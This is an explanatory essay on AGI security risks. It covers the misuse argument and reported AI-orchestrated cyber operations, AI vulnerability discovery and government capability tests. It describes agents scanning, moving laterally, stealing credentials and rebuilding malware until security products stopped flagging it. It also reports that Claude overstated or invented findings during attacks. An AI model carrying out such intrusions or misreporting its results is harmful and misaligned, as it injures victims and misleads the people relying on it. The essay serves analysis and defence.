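# Strategic risks of artificial general intelligence: cyberattacks, biological misuse and private developers

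## What the strategic argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Leading AI companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and security analysts have begun to study what its arrival would mean. Their work covers both rivalry between states and the risks from non-state actors, meaning criminal groups, terrorist groups, companies and individuals who act without a government's direction. Analysts fear that highly capable AI will let these actors cause harm that once only states could cause, especially through cyberattacks and biological weapons.

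The argument behind that fear has five premises:

1. The ability to destroy on a large scale has been scarce, because it took rare materials, long training or a large organisation.
2. AI makes expertise and skilled labour cheap, so people can attempt things for which they have neither the schooling nor the staff.
3. Some of the people who gain the ability will use it.
4. A few private firms control the supply of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
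5. Governments are slow to see what those models can do, and slow to act on it.

Premises 1 to 3 would establish a danger, but not a failure to contain it. Governments already restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens, which some people would misuse if they could. On this argument, AI is different because companies make the decisions about access and safeguards, and officials may learn of a dangerous capability only after its developer does.

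### AGI as strategists use the word

Jim Mitre heads the global and emerging risks division at RAND, a US policy research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) described AGI as intelligence at or above the human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, later commissioned a volume of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), in which each contributor chose their own definition. Most of these definitions describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy.

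Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a stricter definition. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at once.

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI unknown and potentially unknowable. They expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not a company crosses it. The threshold matters even less for the misuse argument. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a system that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, even if it is useless for contract law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen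 Strategy Group, a US policy forum. In it, he warns that malicious actors could use advanced AI for mass destruction even before AGI exists.

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual candidates for such early misuse. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin singles them out from eight weapons technologies because the relevant abilities are largely a matter of software, the potential damage is high and the barriers to their spread are falling. He describes his scores as initial intuition, and he rates war between states as the larger threat overall.

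In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to AI. He also thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specific training in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. These are his own judgements, and his company sells such models. Developers have released stronger models since then.

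### The five problems of Mitre and Predd

Mitre based his testimony on a paper he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published the month before. It opens with the question of what the US government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He then names five problems.

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
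- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it well. Mitre notes that in military history adoption has counted for more than being first to a breakthrough.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might help people without training to develop dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: AGI might act on its own account, outside human control.
- Instability: the race for AGI might provoke conflict, since states respond to what they believe a rival is about to achieve as well as to what it has.

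The misuse argument depends on the problem of nonexperts. Mitre calls an AI in this role a "malicious mentor", one that explains the specific steps towards a weapon and puts them in context. Unlike a library, a mentor responds to the pupil. Amodei compares the process to technical support, in which an expert helps a caller with no technical background through one fault after another, though here the exchange might last weeks or months. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he answers that other technologies are lowering the barriers to execution too. These include agents, which are AI models that receive tools and carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Premise 2 requires some expertise, which the mentor supplies, and some labour, which the agent supplies.

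The case for wonder weapons is contested, but the nonexpert problem may not depend on it. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever make a disarming first strike on a nuclear power safe to attempt. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, no one could rehearse them in the real world, and the defender could add decoys or hide more weapons. Yet Fearon regards the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction as the main threat that AGI poses to national security. These positions are consistent because a state that attacks a nuclear rival must eliminate nearly every means of retaliation, whereas a terrorist needs only one undefended place. Deterrence, whether by nuclear weapons or by threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, also has little effect on an attacker who has no territory to lose and may not expect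 to survive.

Work on one of the problems can make another worse. Mitre stressed this point in a talk that NSI (2025) summarised under the same title as the testimony. Bengio makes the same point about his own four classes of threat: hostile use by adversaries, damage to democratic processes, the concentration of power in whoever controls the most advanced AI, and loss of human control. He argues that racing to reach AGI before an adversary could raise the other risks.

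### Bostrom, Amodei and Bengio on misuse

The core of the argument predates current AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated the materials, and he thinks many cities would have been lost. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that physics made the bomb hard to build, since policy had no part in it.

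Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what they forbid, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

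Amodei describes how AI in particular could increase the risk. Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and he suspects that the two are negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. The people most drawn to mass killing usually lack the skill and discipline. A model that could guide them through the work would break that correlation. Biological attacks worry him most because they could kill millions and are hard to defend against. He writes that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and that defenders may keep pace with enough investment.

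Bengio's contribution is relevant to premises 4 and 5. He writes that frontier development is "fully in private hands", under rules that impose few or no restrictions, and that new models may reach users before guardrails, countermeasures or treaties are ready. By contrast, the US government ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, so it knew what it had. Mitre observes that one difficulty with AI is that government is not developing it. He wants officials to learn the state of the technology, experiment with it themselves and plan for surprises.

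### Who attacks, and what AI adds

How much difference AI makes depends on who is using it, and analysts commonly separate four tiers of actor. An individual has only personal skill, money and time. A small group can divide the work; Bostrom's benchmark is five semi-skilled people working for a year. Organised crime has funds, specialists and a supply chain, but it wants profit, which mass death would hurt. A state has laboratories, intelligence services and legal cover, but it also has a population and territory that an enemy can attack in retaliation. These tiers are rough. A wealthy terrorist organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, may have resources closer to those of organised crime but the motives of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

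Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means open to them, such as the internet. A mediocre answer may therefore give a beginner more uplift than a perfect answer gives an expert, who may have managed just as well without it. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several areas relevant to biological weapons, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Tripling a one-in-five chance would make success more likely than not, but failure would still be almost certain if the original chance were one in 10,000.

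### A simple model of expected attacks

A short formula shows how the premises combine:

*expected successful attacks per year = people able to make a serious attempt × share of them willing to try in that year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

The figures below are invented and estimate nothing. They show only how the result moves.

| Invented case | People able | Share willing | Chance of success | Attacks per year |
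|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| Newly able non-experts, as willing as experts | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Newly able non-experts, five times as willing | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Newly able non-experts, almost never willing | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Experts alone would produce one successful attack per century on average. In the second case, each newcomer is no more malicious than an expert and a hundred times less likely to succeed, but there are a thousand times as many newcomers, so they produce a successful attack every ten years on average. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*). Over a decade, that is about 10 per cent for the experts and about 63 per cent for the newcomers. Bostrom argues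 similarly that in a world where bombs are easy to make, disaster almost follows from the law of large numbers if there is a small but appreciable chance that any randomly selected person would want to use one.

The formula does not allow for changes in the share of willing people, though Bostrom expects the idea to become more salient everywhere once one attack has taken place. It also omits how destructive each attack is. In Bostrom's account, the easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation, while a more destructive attack can be a threat even if it is harder to carry out. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a disease that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to threaten civilisation.

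### The objection from scarce intent

The last row of the table shows the main objection. Ten million people may be able to attack, but there will be almost no attacks if hardly any of them are willing. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 article in Transformer, quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival. He thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and his answer is that most people do not want to commit it. Skill alone has plainly not been enough to cause mass deaths, since the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

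Organisation may also be scarce. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Amodei concedes that a biological attack may not appeal to the disturbed individuals he worries about, because it could infect the attacker, does not fit the military fantasies many violent people hold, is hard to aim at a chosen victim and might take months of patience.

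Amodei begins his reply with the correlation between ability and motive. Harmless biologists have training and careers to protect, so their record is little evidence of how untrained people would behave with the same ability. Some people with a motive are also patient; the hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent a long time preparing. Amodei would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people, and the motive needs to arise only once. Mitre's answer to the point about organisation is that agents may take over some of the tasks that once required colleagues.

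The reply shows that the past cannot settle the matter, but not that the share of newcomers willing to attack is large enough to matter, and no one has measured that share. Transformer notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has occurred, so the gravest warnings still rest on limited evidence and theory. The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks. Money supplies a motive, criminal groups are already organised, and Amodei reports that AI-led attacks have taken place, including large-scale espionage for states. It is doubtful whether such attacks would be severe enough, since even a great many successful intrusions can fall short of a catastrophe.

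## How AI takes over the stages of a cyberattack

An intrusion into a computer network happens in stages. Attackers study the target, get into one account or machine, spread to others, and steal or damage what they find. Criminals then try to make money from the result. Each stage used to take hours of skilled work, so the number of victims a group could handle depended on how many people it had. Until 2025, AI mostly helped with single tasks, such as writing malicious code. Attackers now use AI agents to carry out several stages in a row, with people stepping in at a few points.

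The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what users ask of its Claude models and its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic labels each group it investigates with GTG (Generative Threat Group) and a number. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes GTG-2002, a criminal who stole data and demanded ransoms. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) covers GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsors. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including that of GTG-20006, whose targets and methods match Russian state espionage, and GTG-50014, criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private.

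| Operation | Operator, according to Anthropic | Reported scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | One criminal | At least 17 organisations in a month | Set the goals and preferred methods |
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets and approved each major step |
| GTG-20006 | Actor consistent with Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose targets and adjusted the automated workflows |
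| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About 200 organisations through one provider | Set general goals and sought payment |

### From reconnaissance to extortion

Reconnaissance means finding out which machines a target exposes to the internet, what software they run and who works there. Scanning programs automated part of this long ago, but someone still had to read the results and decide what was worth trying. In the August 2025 case, Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and technology. The extortionist largely attacked whatever the scans showed to be open. In GTG-1002's campaign, people chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude Code then mapped several targets at once, kept separate notes on each and catalogued hundreds of services.

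Attackers commonly get in through a known flaw that the victim has not fixed, a stolen password or an employee they can deceive. Much of the work was adapting a general method to a particular system. In an example Anthropic gives from GTG-1002, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing and testing code to exploit it, and using that code. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. GTG-50014 relied more on stolen credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves. One member's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning program to search them for keys that developers had left inside, so AI does not account for all of the scale in that case.

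Moving from the first machine to the rest of the network, which specialists call lateral movement, used to take the most experience, because every network is different and an intruder has to work out which credentials work on which systems. Once GTG-1002's operators approved, Claude collected credentials, tried them on internal systems and mapped what each one could reach. People reviewed the credentials and authorised entry to especially sensitive systems. GTG-50014 went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says the people directing such attacks often did not understand the network they were in and left the details to the AI.

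Intruders also have to stay hidden, and GTG-20006 automated that part of the work. Many security products recognise malware by code they have seen before. In the past, each new detection forced attackers to rewrite their programs, which took time. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products had begun to flag its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The method defeats only defences that look for known code. Defences that look for unusual behaviour could still notice an account that suddenly copies whole mailboxes, whatever program it uses.

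Copying data is often quicker than making sense of it. In another example from GTG-1002, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. GTG-20006 used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material, and also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

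A GTG-50014 affiliate broke into a company that runs software for other businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of that company's customers. It then took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 corporate customers. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate case, an attacker used Claude to help take data from thousands of organisations through another provider. Anthropic describes theft in all four operations but no destruction of systems. Physically damaging industrial equipment involves different obstacles.

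Extortion once required someone to read the stolen files, judge what the victim could pay and write a convincing threat. The August 2025 extortionist gave much of this work to Claude Code, which analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote notes with exact financial figures, staff numbers and the regulations a leak would breach. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than lock victims' computers, as ransomware does. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. In its 2026 cases, the company found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, turning stolen data into money and reviewing results.

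### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable, and it says they are not typical misuse. Three members of its staff studied a broader sample in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, and recorded 13,873 observations. An account can appear in more than one row of the table below.

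| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to move through a live network. The later stages also made up little of the recorded activity, with lateral movement accounting for 0.7 per cent of the observations, moving stolen data out for 2.8 per cent, and disruption or destruction for 2.8 per cent. Someone who asks for malicious code may never break into anything, so the figures describe requests for help more than completed attacks.

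Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, but it does not estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. It also gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, which is partly why attackers who do these things have the highest scores.

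The sample also excludes accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so an attacker who used a competitor's system or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) would not appear in the sample.

An operation can also be dangerous for reasons that a count of its techniques doesn't measure. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, which let it run one stage after another without waiting for a person to type the next request.

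### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work, and called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack executed largely without human intervention. Security specialists quickly questioned this. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the company had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the attackers' computer addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a critic who asked what information the attackers had taken and how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported the view that Anthropic had probably played down the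 human role.

The percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times arrived at several per second. No person could type that fast, so software was clearly sending them. But people had built that software, which tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. The speed of the requests does not show how much of the judgement came from Claude and how much from the software around it.

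The human share of the work also depends on how it is measured. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operator was active for between about 1 and 14 per cent of the total time, depending on which ends of the time ranges one uses. The human share might look much larger if measured by the number of decisions, since the operators chose the targets and approved the attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final theft. Outsiders cannot check any of these measures without the logs.

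Anthropic has given differing accounts of how autonomously Claude acted in the August 2025 extortion case. In an interview reproduced by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, the company wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in that case, contrasting it with GTG-1002. Both statements can be true if Claude worked at every stage while a person gave directions, but they give different impressions of how far the technology had advanced.

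Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray suggests that this unreliability may explain why the group breached only a few of its roughly 30 targets. That is possible, but nobody has published the success rate of a comparable human team against the same organisations, so the low number alone is weak evidence about AI.

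GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers already use, and it used custom software mainly to connect them to Claude. Critics took this as a sign that little was new. Anthropic concluded instead that other groups could easily copy an attack assembled from freely available parts. Later events support Anthropic's view. By September 2026, the company was finding attackers who had downloaded public agent frameworks that reproduce much of the same design.

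The company has addressed one of Murray's objections. Its September 2026 report lists technical traces for several operations, such as internet addresses and domains, which defenders can compare with their own records. These traces help establish that an attack took place and who was behind it, but defenders can't use them to confirm how much the AI did, because only the developer has the conversations.

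### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google has independent sources, including its own models and Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates breaches for victims. Its assessments became more serious during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. The May edition reported a transition to using AI on an industrial scale.

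The November edition went further, reporting that attackers were using agents for whole stages of live intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). On a server its operator had left exposed, investigators found a system that turned newly published software fixes into working attacks and launched them without human approval. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

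Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google still expected fully autonomous, sophisticated attacks to be three to six months away. Google also found that current tools handle simple flaws and leave many traces, because their users accept less stealth in return for speed. This agrees with Anthropic's account that agents now do much of the work and that the methods are familiar.

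Other security companies have also published cases. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* summarises a CrowdStrike report on four campaigns between May and August 2026. In one, an attacker used two Claude Code agents to target at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina. One agent selected the next step from a prepared plan, and the other carried it out. In another campaign, a Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage process with a single command and gave Claude Code wide freedom to choose how to break in. The group stole data on corporate clients from an American provider of customer-management software.

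NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation that the security firm TrendAI investigated in October 2026. The 44 agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* covers the security firm Straiker's claim that AI agents had targeted more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Both figures count targets rather than victims, and no one has independently verified Straiker's claim for all of the organisations.

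Microsoft's corroboration is more limited. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the method GTG-20006 used to reach guests through hotel wireless networks. That report supports the account of the intrusion, but not necessarily of AI's role in it.

Governments have also begun to report AI-assisted attacks. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The same month, India's national cyber response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

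*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, had collected 289 reported cases by 17 November 2026. Its first entries for OpenAI's ChatGPT, from February 2024, cover five groups that used it only as an assistant. According to the database, AI itself did attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of these 92 cases and was semi-autonomous in the other 67. These are counts of published reports, so greater attention to AI would raise them even if attackers changed nothing. The evidence is also uneven, with 146 cases rated as confirmed and only 57 reported by two or more independent publishers.

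### Whether attackers still need skill

Anthropic claims that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that state and non-state groups now differ more in intent than in ability. Its state cases are GTG-1002 and GTG-20006. The non-state cases are the extortionist, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist whose campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks was large enough that it would once have suggested a team. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people connected with the targeted political movement.

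Few of these people were beginners, however. The extortionist gave Claude Code a written guide to preferred methods, and the activist built a custom scanner. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that targeted around 50 organisations, included two undergraduates at a school of computer engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company. Klein's comment on the August 2025 case was also narrower than the later claim. He said that a single *sophisticated* actor could now do what had once taken a team of such actors.

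Attackers with little training provide better tests. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported on a beginner who breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex but left serious flaws in his own work. CrowdStrike's report describes an Indonesian attacker of limited ability who compromised several government domains and some private companies. He had assembled more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions for Claude Code, mostly from public sources, and at times had to intervene manually to keep the model going. The FBI reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), it warned that ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets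 at once.

The evidence for the claim is strong if "sophisticated" means speed, range of techniques and number of victims, but weak if it means stealth or invention. Anthropic concedes that none of the 2026 operations it reported depended on an entirely novel technique, although the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software. Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV in October 2026 that state attackers who experiment with AI are "still far away from the best humans". CrowdStrike expects low-skilled attackers to manage campaigns on the scale of organised crime or state-linked groups within 12 months, which implies that it thinks most cannot do so yet.

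Premise 2 of the strategic argument holds that AI makes both expertise and labour cheap. The evidence so far is stronger for labour. An individual can now attack as many organisations as a small group once could, but a state can give the same AI agents to a large staff that has its own intelligence and can spend years on a target. Anthropic's cases also predate wide criminal use of the strongest systems. The attackers used weaker models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

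## When cyberattacks become large-scale harm

Thousands of computer break-ins can cost a country money and expose private data without amounting to a catastrophe. When criminals copy a company's customer records, the company can usually operate as normal the next day. The harm can be much larger if many organisations run the same software, so that one flaw exposes them all, or if people find flaws faster than anyone fixes them. It can also grow if the computers control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines or refrigerators.

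### Shared software

Shared software makes failures happen at the same time. In an invented example, each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of losing its computers in any given week. If the causes are unrelated, about ten hospitals lose their computers in a typical week, and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 run the same flawed program and fail together, the average is still ten a week, but the failures all come in one week out of 100, when no hospital has a working computer.

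A single software flaw can affect many systems, as two discoveries from 2026 show. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank website look genuine, but the library's maintainers have since fixed it. In October, AI-assisted research helped uncover a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that a large proportion of the world's websites use, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sent organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about PHP flaws.

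Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the company's partners, a major attack on that one partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. It does not define "affect", which could mean anything from a leaked password to a lost water supply.

### The flaws Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its AI model Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had given the model only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older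 Claude model.

The partners counted the 10,000 flaws themselves, mostly in code that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and published what happened to the findings. This evidence is better because independent security firms checked a sample of them.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
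|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them, so the later rows are not simply a subset of the earlier ones. About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but only 62 per cent were as severe as the model had estimated. If the checked findings are typical, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings are high or critical.

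Maintainers had fixed only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, called the data fishy. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It also offers three explanations for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some fixes appear without an announcement, and maintainers are overloaded. Several told the company that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

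The count is therefore early, taken less than seven weeks after the project's launch. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but the true average is probably longer if that figure covers only flaws already fixed.

Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's comparison suggests that it is, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding and exploiting the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right, restricting this model protects less than Anthropic suggests, because attackers can find many of the same flaws with other tools.

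### Tests of whole attacks

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also measures whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

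Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The results also do not measure the odds of breaking into a real company, because AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the test begins with the attacker already inside. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and found that the models would probably have done better with more.

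AISI measures the rate of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

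These estimates are less reliable for the strongest models because the tasks are now too easy to measure them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The February figure, however, stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups used different tasks and success rates, so their agreement that the doubling time is a matter of months is more informative than the exact figures.

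### The patch gap

When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Anyone who has not installed the fix is then in more danger than before. The patch gap is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on systems where the fix is not yet installed. In the simplest case:

*days exposed = days to install the fix − days to build an exploit*

If the exploit takes longer to build than the fix takes to install, the exposure is zero. The figures below are invented.

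| System | Days to install the fix | Days to build an exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, before AI | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Company, after AI speeds up attackers | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Company, installing fixes faster in response | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Factory that updates once a year, before AI | 365 | 20 | 345 |
| Factory, after AI speeds up attackers | 365 | 1 | 364 |

The company's exposure nearly triples, even though it is as careful as before. To get back to ten days of exposure, it has to install fixes almost three times as fast. The factory was already exposed for most of the year, so faster exploits add little to its exposure. AI endangers the factory mainly by increasing the number of people who understand its equipment well enough to attack it.

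The time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation was shrinking before the strongest models existed. In May 2025, the NCSC said it had already fallen to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. The automated system that Google's investigators found on an exposed server in 2026 was built to shorten this time by turning newly published fixes into working attacks.

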